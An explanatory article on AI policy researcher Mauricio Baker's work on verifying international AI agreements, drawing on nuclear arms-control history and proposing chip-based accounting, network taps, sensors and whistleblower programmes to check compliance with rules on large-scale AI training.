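# Mauricio Baker: career and research in AI governance

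## Who is Mauricio Baker, and how did Baker enter AI governance?

Mauricio Baker is an AI policy researcher at RAND, an American research institute that advises governments, and a doctoral student at the University of Oxford. He mainly studies how countries could check each other's compliance with agreements on artificial intelligence. Most of the methods he proposes rely on hardware, specifically the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Baker studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford and did his early policy research as a contractor for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. That work led to a long 2023 paper on how lessons from verifying nuclear treaties could apply to treaties on AI.

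### The field and its vocabulary

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI, and the study of them. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook on the subject, defines the field similarly, as the "norms and institutions shaping how AI is built and deployed", plus the policy and research work aimed at making the technology turn out well. The field includes, for example, a statute on safety tests and a company's private rule about when to release a model.

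Baker works in technical AI governance, a narrower part of the field. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, defined it as the use of technical analysis to identify needs for governance and to inform policy decisions. As a cautionary example, Bucknall notes that policymakers promoted watermarking while its technical prospects were still uncertain. Watermarking hides a signal in AI-made text or images so that software can recognise them later. Bucknall sorts technical AI governance by what a rule is aimed at (data, compute, models or deployment) and by what the people applying it need to be able to do, such as assess a system or verify a claim. Most of Baker's work falls under both compute and verification. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), which Baker co-wrote with many others, sets out unsolved questions across the field.

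Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised AI chips in data centers. During training, a model learns through repeated small adjustments to its weights, the numbers inside it. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips at once. Progress in AI also depends on algorithms and data, so a treaty could in principle set rules on any of the three. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concentrated on compute because the other two are harder to track. Algorithms and datasets can cross borders as files, while a data center full of chips stays in place and uses a lot of electricity. Baker adds that the supply chain for high-end chips is far more concentrated than the one for uranium, so inspectors should have fewer places to watch.

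Baker names some of the drawbacks of this choice. Checks on chips cannot address every important risk from AI. A rule that applies above a certain amount of compute becomes outdated as algorithms improve, because developers can then get the same capability from fewer chips, so someone has to keep revising the threshold. A regime limited to data centers works only if people cannot get around it by using commodity chips.

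Verification, in this field, means checking that the parties to an agreement follow its rules. Baker describes an optimistic scenario in which a few countries leading in AI agree that an independent safety auditor must approve any training run on their territory with certain high-risk characteristics, possibly including the amount of compute, before it starts. If the countries carried this out well, developers in the group could no longer get ahead of more careful ones there by skimping on safety. The scheme would still depend on countries outside the group being cautious, far behind, deterred or blocked in some other way.

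Baker also sketches two narrower rules, without endorsing either. One would stop a model's training once its skill at cyberattacks passed a set level on an objective benchmark. The other would require large models for autonomous weapons to be trained to resist inputs meant to confuse them.

These rules are of little use if a party can break them unnoticed. Baker argues that weak checks deter cheating less, give each state more reason to cheat first in case the other does, and make cheating harder to stop. In a footnote, he gives two assumptions behind this argument. The first is that states can tell when checks are weak, and he thinks they usually can because experts closely examine any system with high stakes. The second is that, without good checks, states face the incentives of either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating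 whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. In an assurance game, each side would rather keep the deal as long as the other does too, so cooperation fails when trust is low.

In the prisoner's dilemma, verification has to expose cheating so that the other side can respond, while in the assurance game it mostly has to reassure. Baker's argument is weaker for a state that would hold back whatever the other side did, perhaps because it fears losing control of its own systems, since neither game describes that state.

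States will refuse even a method that catches cheating if it exposes trade or state secrets or costs too much. Much of the technical work therefore aims to let an inspector confirm that a company kept the rule while learning very little else. One tool Baker mentions is a tamper-evident log, a record of a chip's activity that would show any later alteration.

Baker has since offered project ideas to junior researchers at MATS, a mentoring programme for work on AI safety and governance. The MATS page *Mauricio Baker* lists several. One is to confirm that a language model's weights are in the parts of memory where the user claims they are, when an untrusted user trains the model on a cluster with trustworthy system software. Another is to describe in detail how a chip's power draw relates to the share of its theoretical capacity used for the model's arithmetic. If the relation were reliable,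 inspectors could learn something about a workload from an electricity meter, without reading any code. A third is to find programs that waste large amounts of computation without affecting the results, presumably because a cheat could use the waste to hide secret work.

### Stanford and the OpenAI contract

Baker holds a bachelor's degree in mathematical and computational science and a master's in computer science, both from Stanford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mauricio Baker* page. His profiles there and at MATS give no years for either degree.

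They also mention a contract with OpenAI's Policy Research team, again without dates. According to the 2023 paper, Baker was an independent contractor and did the research "primarily" in that capacity. He signed it with a Stanford affiliation and email address, so the contract probably overlapped with his time at the university. Of the paper's 126 references, only two date from 2023 and about twenty from 2022, which suggests that he gathered much of the material in 2022.

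OpenAI's support is awkward because the company trains the kind of models that such a treaty would cover. Baker thanks OpenAI for its support, with the usual note that the views are not necessarily the company's. The paper does not seem to favour OpenAI, since it recommends preparations that would make outside checks on large training runs easier, but the support is still worth keeping in mind when reading it.

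Matthijs Maas, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe had already looked to nuclear arms control for lessons about AI. By Baker's own account, he could find nobody who had looked closely at the verification side of the comparison, so he wrote a paper on it. He was cautiously optimistic in it about treaties on the most compute-intensive AI development. He then spent two years at RAND before starting his doctorate at Oxford, and he has kept a RAND fellowship alongside it.

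### Early supporters

In the 2023 paper, Baker most warmly thanks Jade Leung, who supported the research throughout. Leung's advice on which research question to choose helped steer Baker, a computer scientist, toward the history of arms inspections. She later commented on drafts.

Baker credits Yonadav Shavit with informing his thinking on hardware-based verification. He also cites a closely related paper that Shavit was writing at the same time, *Verifying Agreements on Large-Scale ML Training via Compute Monitoring* (2023; "ML" is machine learning), which describes one way chips could supply the evidence a treaty needs. Baker's own paper covers the history and politics and refers readers to Shavit for the engineering, including much of the case that such checks may be feasible without revealing secrets or wasting much computation. A good part of Baker's optimism therefore depends on that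 engineering working.

John Carlson, Warren Stern and Kuhan Jeyapragasan also gave feedback. Carlson had been publishing since at least 1999 on nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons. One of his papers, from 2006, came out of Australia's safeguards office. Baker cites three of Carlson's papers, so he was getting comments from someone whose work he relied on. Baker says in a footnote that one expert reviewer, whom he does not name, disagreed with him about whether the wish to avoid passing new laws had been a significant obstacle in nuclear negotiations.

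According to the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Jeyapragasan was a Stanford student from 2015 to 2020 and did a lot to organise and improve the campus effective altruism group. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.) The group's *Meet the Team* page credits Jeyapragasan and other members with founding the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and incubating MATS, the programme where Baker later became a mentor. No first-hand evidence has surfaced that Baker belonged to the group, the Initiative, or any student society for AI safety. Thanks for feedback don't establish membership, because people often thank outsiders.

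No evidence has surfaced that Baker held a post or fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that runs seasonal fellowships. A reader might assume a connection because GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* page lists OpenAI, RAND and Oxford among the places its alumni have gone, and Baker has been at all three. At least one Stanford EA alumnus has also worked on compute governance at both GovAI and RAND.

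Baker did read GovAI's work. He refers readers to a 2021 GovAI study by Zaidi and Dafoe for a broader discussion of where the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons holds and where it fails. The study examines the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal from 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

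## What did Baker conclude from nuclear arms control?

In the April 2023 paper, done mostly under the OpenAI contract, Baker asked whether states could verify a treaty on AI. His answer was a qualified yes. It applies only to rules on training large models with thousands of specialised chips, verified through mechanisms built into those chips. Within those limits, he argued, states that prepared properly would mostly face problems they had already handled in nuclear arms control.

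Baker chose nuclear weapons because they provide most of the evidence, with over fifty years of international verification and more than a dozen agreements that require it. He counted only two other major arms control agreements since the Second World War that do. He read treaty texts, a textbook on nonproliferation, negotiating histories and accounts by Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the talks on New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia. He used these to work out how each system operated, what it missed and what the negotiators had argued about. His account of those arguments is the thinnest part because, as he admits, public sources leave out a lot of the bargaining.

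### Three kinds of treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any. The treaty's safeguards are largely bookkeeping. Each country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts by counting, weighing and sampling. They leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Measuring everything would take too long, so they check enough randomly chosen items to have a 90 to 95% chance of noticing if someone has removed roughly a bomb's worth of the most sensitive material. Baker points out that reporting helps even when a country lies, because a detailed lie is easier to catch. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration.

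The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) signed a separate series of treaties to limit their own missiles, bombers and warheads. The earliest, from 1972, relied on satellites and other remote sensing because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspections. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other side's inspectors checked, often with only a tape measure. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The inspectors had an X-ray machine to confirm that the factory was making only a permitted single-warhead missile. In total, there were about 850 on-site inspections under the treaty,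 according to Glaser's *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (2024). START I, signed in 1991, and New START extended inspections to long-range weapons.

Nuclear test bans need few inspectors because a worldwide network of about 300 stations, the International Monitoring System, detects the sound waves and airborne particles that nuclear explosions give off. Analysts use these readings to locate the explosion. The network operates even though the treaty it was built to verify, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, has never entered into force.

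### What the systems caught and missed

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each type. For nonproliferation, that system is ordinary safeguards plus an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear activity. Inspectors with those powers wiped surfaces at three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. The monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

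The INF Treaty is a less clear case, but Baker tentatively judges its monitoring adequate. Twenty-six years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. Russia had started work on it about five years earlier, but the missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its testing. Five years after the accusation, Russia had still deployed fewer than 100.

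The record contains few serious tests of verification. No state is known to have tried to build or run secret plants for making nuclear fuel or bomb material while under an Additional Protocol, and neither superpower is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. Good verification may have deterred them, or they may not have wanted to cheat, and we can't tell which from the record. The IAEA can also be slow to reach conclusions. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared material or activities.

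The weaker systems did fail. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities under ordinary safeguards without the IAEA noticing. The IAEA also missed research in Yugoslavia and purchases South Korea made to build a bomb. None of these countries acquired a nuclear weapon. North Korea acquired one after leaving the NPT, though there are some procedural doubts about its exit.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocols

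Iraq came closest. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities, while part of the secret weapons programme operated in buildings next door. The IAEA's agreement with Iraq covered declared nuclear material and gave inspectors no routine right to look in those buildings. The outside world learned how far the programme had got only in 1991, after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had also planned to take uranium from a reactor the inspectors monitored. It abandoned that plan when coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

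The agreements did allow "special inspections" elsewhere in a country, but in practice the IAEA asked for one only when it already had credible evidence of a violation, so they were a poor way to search for hidden facilities. Baker collects several explanations from experts for why negotiators in the early 1970s left this gap, and warns that the experts usually offer little evidence. According to them, negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plant, thought most countries would be unable to build a complete fuel cycle of their own, and had no good method for finding hidden facilities. The experts also say governments would not have accepted inspectors roaming freely. Baker blames the gap on fragile assumptions and too little flexibility to correct them later.

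After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as demanding design information earlier and taking environmental samples, which involves wiping surfaces to pick up stray nuclear particles. Wider powers needed a new agreement, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a template called the Model Additional Protocol. Its principal author, Laura Rockwood, also co-wrote *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), which says the Iraqi discovery prompted the whole effort. In 2015 Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, compared Iraq's effect on safeguards to Chernobyl's effect on safety.

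A state with an Additional Protocol must report on uranium mines, centrifuge factories, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to visit almost anywhere else in the country, with some exceptions for the host.

Each state has to accept the protocol separately. Over half of the NPT's non-nuclear members had done so by the time of the 2023 paper, but many had not. The IAEA also still depends on outside help to find undeclared facilities. It has investigated such facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where it had exceptional powers after the war. An AI inspectorate would probably need similar tips to find a hidden data center.

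### From nuclear inspections to AI chips

Baker identified eleven pressures on negotiators, from fear of spies to the demands of individual politicians. For example, New START includes the exchange of missile flight-test data partly because some senators wanted it, although Gottemoeller thought the treaty no longer needed it. Baker expected three of the eleven pressures to matter most for AI: secrecy and security, direct cost, and cultural and legal barriers. He then compared each with the nuclear record. He considered a difficulty manageable if some nuclear system had faced one at least as bad, states had adopted that system anyway, and it had worked well.

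Almost every country has told the IAEA where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. Disclosing a data center's address seems like a smaller loss of secrecy. States have also let inspectors get close to objects whose details had to stay secret. Under New START, the hosts opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design.

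Covers don't work for software, and the nuclear record on protecting secrets without them is less encouraging than Baker's examples suggest. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that could confirm key properties of weapons material while hiding the sensitive measurements. They identified only possible approaches for plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the project's end to fading political interest and unsettled questions, including how each side could be sure the equipment was genuine. Designers of a privacy-preserving check on AI chips would also have to work out how each side could be sure of this.

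The historical evidence is strongest for legal and cultural barriers. The IAEA first inspected research reactors, then all of a country's declared facilities, and undeclared ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. An official IAEA history that Baker quotes says states would once have regarded unannounced inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". The superpowers likewise tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones. Changes that the IAEA could make by majority vote also spread faster than those that national legislatures had to ratify.

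To prepare, Baker therefore recommends that researchers develop private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, and that states set up an early, incomplete verification system with flexible powers, which they can extend when the politics allow. To show that the pieces could work together, he sketches a system of accounts for AI chips, modelled on uranium accounts, with at least five overlapping ways to catch someone hiding large numbers of chips. He says the sketch is not a policy proposal.

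Whether anyone can build such chip checks is an engineering question that can't be settled from nuclear history. The history is more useful for judging the early system, though Iraq is mixed evidence. Ordinary safeguards were also an early, incomplete system, and they were eventually extended, but only after a near-disaster.

### What would inspections cost?

An appendix to the paper compares the burden of inspecting AI chips with that of the IAEA inspections states already accept. Baker calls the figures back-of-the-envelope and concludes only that AI inspections would cost less than IAEA inspections or, at worst, under ten times as much.

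| Measure | IAEA safeguards | Baker's estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | About 2,900 | No total; 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, fewer with advanced AI chips |
| Items examined per year | 25,000 seals and about 140,000 other items | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
| Output lost to interruptions, as a share of gross world product | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The 140,000 items come from assuming that inspectors visit 80% of 700 nuclear facilities and examine 250 items at each. For AI, Baker supposes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and that the world has 2.5 billion chips capable of it, far more than manufacturers were making at the time. Inspectors draw chips at random and want a 90% chance of picking at least one that someone is misusing. The number they must examine each year is

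F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where p is the chance of detection, M the number of chips in the violation, N the total number of chips and F how many times a year they repeat the exercise. With p at 90% and F at 1, this comes to about 2.3 times N/M. A violation with 10,000 chips would therefore mean 580,000 examinations, roughly three and a half times the IAEA's count. One with 100,000 chips would mean 58,000, about a third of it.

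To estimate lost output, Baker takes nuclear energy sales to be 0.4% of gross world product and assumes that inspections shut the average plant for two days a year. For AI, he assumes that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day and, to be very cautious, that AI chips produce all of the world's output. Inspectors have to examine 0.023% of all chips to catch a 10,000-chip violation, however many chips there are, so the lost output is 0.023% × 100/365, or about 0.006% of gross world product.

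The result depends heavily on assumptions about the size of the violation and AI chips' share of world output. If 1,000 chips were enough, the loss would rise tenfold to about 0.06%, some thirty times the nuclear figure. If AI chips produced 1% of world output, the loss would fall a hundredfold.

Several of Baker's inputs are dated. Baker based the 10,000-chip threshold on PaLM, a Google language model from 2022 that used about 6,000 chips over two months. Chips have improved since, so the same training run now takes fewer of them. The data center counts come from sources dated 2019 to 2022, one of which reported that the number had doubled in five years. The nuclear sales figure is from 2022, a year of record energy costs, so it probably makes the IAEA's burden look a little heavier than it is. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities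 a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Their count of activities is close to Baker's, but their count of facilities is nearly double, perhaps because it includes smaller sites.

The estimate also leaves out some potentially large costs, including the expense of building the mechanisms into chips and any slowdown they cause. It assumes that inspectors can check chip factories without stopping production. Staff could also be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The formula works only for chips that inspectors can sample, so it excludes the cost of searching for undeclared sites, the task at which safeguards failed in Iraq.

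### How far does the comparison hold?

One of the main differences Baker lists is that nuclear negotiators had seen what the weapons could do, whereas some of the dangers of AI were still speculative in 2023. He therefore expected states to accept only less burdensome verification for AI, unless they came to take the risks more seriously. This affects his whole argument, because governments that doubt the dangers of AI may refuse burdens they accepted out of fear of nuclear war.

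Another difference is that enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, while AI training leaves no obvious equivalent. This may be a bigger problem than the paper makes it sound. An Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit almost any location to take environmental samples, and to use other methods if the samples don't settle the matter. If treaty writers copied that clause for AI, inspectors could enter a suspected data center and have no comparable test to run. They could still look for chips, and a large cluster is hard to hide from inspectors inside the building.

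Inspectors may also need to know what a chip has been used for, and Baker says nuclear verification has no obvious counterpart to this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same objection: nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and nobody has an equivalent for detecting a harmful AI system in advance. Baker's approach avoids some of this problem, since a rule about how much compute a developer uses doesn't require anyone to judge the model, although a rule that stops training at a certain level of hacking skill does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep rewriting their procedures, whereas those of the chemical weapons treaty have largely stayed the same since 1997.

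Other researchers have looked beyond nuclear weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also draws on agreements about chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. START I scored highest, at about 59, followed by New START and the INF Treaty, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19. The paper attributes the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that two rivals with similar arsenals had equal reason and equal power to demand strict checks of each other. Agreements among many states tended to have weaker verification, even when the weapons were as dangerous.

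If that is right, Baker's most intrusive precedents apply best to a deal between two evenly matched AI powers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a counterexample in the same data, since it scored about 49 even though the parties were far from equal. The scores also measure what a treaty provides for and are weak evidence of whether it detects cheating. Wan and colleagues expect reporting requirements to be easier to achieve in AI agreements than deep access to systems or training data.

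Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose study came out of the same two-day research event in Uppsala, examined 33 treaties and raised a problem for Baker's chip accounts. His sketch uses challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a suspicious site, to settle doubts about hidden data centers. They write that, historically, nobody has demanded one when a great power backs the suspected party. They propose that unusual patterns in compute use trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

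Nuclear verification tools also seem to vary in how well they transfer to AI. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools and discussed three in detail. Krawec rated a shared database of public information highly feasible and voluntary reporting by companies moderately feasible. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data center, the closest match to Baker's chip accounts, ranked last because no international body has the power to require them. Krawec mostly judged near-term feasibility, so the ratings fit Baker's advice to start small, but they also show how far away the full system is.

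### The treaties since 2023

The nuclear agreements have fared badly. Russia had already suspended its participation in New START when Baker's paper came out, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Its expiry left the United States and Russia without a limit on their long-range nuclear arms for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), an episode of their arms control podcast. The INF Treaty had collapsed in 2019, which Mayhew and colleagues blame partly on the two sides' failure to make full use of the commission they had set up to settle disputes. The test ban treaty is still not in force.

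The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The United States wants China in any new treaty. But China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains.

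American monitoring did find the Russian missile before the INF Treaty collapsed in the dispute over it, so this history doesn't mean that the inspections failed. Baker had set aside other reasons why treaties fail, such as international tension and lack of political will. But his argument relies on what states have accepted before, and none of the US-Russian inspection systems he studied is running today. They date from 1987, 1991 and 2010, when the two governments were on better terms, and it's unclear whether either would accept as much inspection now, for missiles or for chips.

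## How does Baker's RAND report propose to verify AI agreements?

In July 2025, Baker and four co-authors published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. In it, they address the engineering of chip checks, most of which Baker's 2023 paper left to others. They conclude that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large AI projects in six largely independent ways. But nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies they would need.

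Baker designed the method, did the interviews and wrote most of the text. Gabriel Kulp, whom MATS lists as a RAND fellow working on the security of sensitive AI data centers, contributed mainly to the work on hardware. Oliver Marks worked on re-running AI workloads and on estimating compute from physical measurements. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, commented on the argument in detail and wrote some of the text. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, managed the research.

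The team reviewed existing research, and Baker interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. He mostly asked them to find errors or answer narrow technical questions, so the interviews weren't a survey of whether experts think verification would work. The team also tried to defeat each verification method and revised any that they managed to defeat. Researchers, including Baker, were still citing the 2025 version of the report in November 2026, so it probably hasn't been replaced yet.

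### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale AI compute use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for multiple months. Companies would confidentially declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they used them for, including the models, data and code. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The company produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
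- Those models, data and code have the properties the rule requires.
- The company did no other large-scale work in its declared data centers.
- The company has no large undeclared clusters.

If all four are true, no large-scale use of chips can have broken the rule. Baker adapted the list from a framework that the IAEA uses.

A careful violator would target the weakest of the four checks, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly that check's chance. For example, if inspectors had a 90% chance of catching cheating on each of the first three checks but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the whole system would have about a 20% chance of catching a violation. This estimate is less accurate if a violator spreads small violations across several checks, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each check.

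Baker and colleagues group their methods into layers that each cover all four points. This overlap raises the chance of catching a violation. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time.

### Chips, network taps and sensors

The most direct layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of each job, confirming, for example, that it trained a model with particular code and data. Confidential Computing lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program they have both examined. Inspectors could use it to test a secret model and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined.

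Chip features give inspectors the fullest view of what a chip does, but inspectors have to trust hardware that a rival may have designed, made and operated. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after making a chip. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly four million data center chips in 2023 alone, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, this layer will have permanent flaws that violators could exploit.

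Network taps are separate devices that would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers so that inspectors could check whether the traffic fits the declared work. Engineers could design taps for security instead of speed and add them to existing data centers. But to give taps access to all the traffic, they would have to modify proprietary equipment right beside the chips or in the same package. Taps placed further away have access to less of it. Taps are also useless on encrypted data unless the company shares the key.

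Analog sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computation took place and compare it with the amount the declared work should have required. To check the declared work, they would re-run random parts of it on a separate, secured cluster. The sensors can be simple and need not interfere with operations, but the estimates are imprecise, so a small amount of hidden work could go undetected.

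Precise checks with taps or sensors might require one device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

Taps and sensors work only at data centers that inspectors know about. To address hidden ones, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, or building chips and servers that stop working without proof of compliance. But inspectors could rely on the second method only after finding the factories, and perhaps the older clusters too. The technical layers are therefore less independent for hidden clusters than for the other three points.

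### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The other three layers depend on people and need little new technology, so states could use them soonest. In a formal whistleblower program, employees could privately read some of their employer's declarations and meet inspectors regularly, with rewards or anonymity for anyone who reported a violation. Staff interviews might expose a violation by accident, when people's accounts conflict. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other state's cooperation, through informants, intercepted communications or hacking. These methods are more hostile than the others, and third parties can't easily check the agencies' claims.

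These methods work best when many people know about a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably omit many of the people who build and maintain the data centers. A state could still limit a violation to a few loyal, closely watched staff. That would weaken all three layers at once, so they may not be fully separate safeguards.

They also protect the technical layers. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker that many people at the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Anyone trying to sabotage a chip's security features might therefore need many accomplices, any of whom could reveal the sabotage.

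### A worked example: tests before deployment

Suppose two countries agree that a frontier model must pass set safety tests before a company deploys it widely. Baker and colleagues list a similar rule among those their methods could cover. Inspectors would have to check for four main ways a company could break the rule.

| Possible violation | Technical check | Check through people |
|---|---|---|
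| The company has one model tested and gives customers another | Inspectors re-run a random sample of outputs, or read the chips' signed records | Engineers who run the service could report the switch |
| The company declares the right model, but it failed or skipped a test | Secured chips run the tests again | Interviewers ask staff about earlier results |
| The company runs an untested model in a declared data center | Inspectors compare network traffic and power use with the declared work | Data center staff could report the extra work |
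| The company runs an untested model in a hidden data center | Inspectors trace missing chips | Builders, suppliers or intelligence agencies could reveal the site |

The tests could run on a cluster that both sides help to secure. Inspectors would supply and guard the computers so that the company couldn't change the result. The company would control what left the building, so it could confirm that the inspectors received only a pass or fail result.

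Testing the public product would not be enough, because a company could use an untested model internally, or recognise the inspectors' questions and treat them differently.

Even if every check worked, a dangerous model could still pass the tests the rule depends on. Baker and colleagues say that existing tests are limited, and they leave test design to others. The rule would also miss deployments too small to count as large-scale. Chip features and network taps might eventually cover some of those, but analog sensors probably could not.

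### How close is it to working?

Baker and colleagues write that states can't have confidence in the technical layers until research makes significant progress. In early 2025, most of the problems they listed were receiving little or no work. The exceptions included work on one family of hardware designs, which received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and work on a wider range, which was expected to receive $2 million to $10 million in 2025. They recommend building prototypes and running pilots, then having leading security experts attack the results before anyone mass-produces them.

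Brundage also co-wrote a parallel study from the same month, *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It concludes more optimistically that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances, some with existing hardware. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since the IAPS study also concludes that other agreements would likely need major investment. Baker's team set itself an especially hard task, which includes proving that a state did not do something, and agrees that narrower claims would be easier to check.

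### Objections

A system that can monitor every large data center, and perhaps switch it off, could be abused. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting inspectors see requests to use chips without the power to veto them. They also decline to recommend work on better lie detectors, and think limiting checks to large-scale compute offers some protection against government overreach. These safeguards would mostly protect states from each other, and would do less for companies or citizens if the governments agreed to misuse the system together. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns of misuse and adds that research on verification could guide evaders.

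Companies and governments may also fear that inspections would expose their secrets. Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors could work through secured computers that release very little information, as in the example above. This reply is strong in principle, but it depends on secure hardware, which is one of the main unsolved problems.

Developers are getting better at training models across many smaller sites, which are harder to find. Baker and colleagues argue that tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers would still help if the sites used AI chips. They accept that the chip, tap and sensor layers would fail if developers could train a dangerous model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices. Verification would then rely on the large number of people likely to be involved.

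Compute thresholds also become outdated, as Baker warned in 2023, so Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability forever. Verification would give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others could build similar systems. The usefulness of that time depends on how quickly the defences can be ready.

AI may also do more of the work at AI companies, leaving fewer human witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, data center workers and overseers, and they hope AI agents will improve the technical checks. In a footnote, they suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though a determined company could remove that training. Automation is a serious problem for the plan because it weakens the layers of verification that are closest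 to ready. If automation moves faster than the hardware research, there could be a period when neither the human checks nor the hardware checks work well.

### Research since the report

Progress since 2025 has been uneven. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a network tap at the boundary of a data center. The tap would record a hash of all data going in and out, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the contents. The company would keep the original data, and inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have the matching work re-run in a secure facility. By the sampling arithmetic in Baker's 2023 cost estimate, if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would give inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic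 there was.

The design also avoids a problem that troubled nuclear negotiators, the need to trust the other side's electronics. Passive optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signal to check. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not directly prevent the work. They designed it mainly for services that answer customers' requests, and it does not address hidden data centers.

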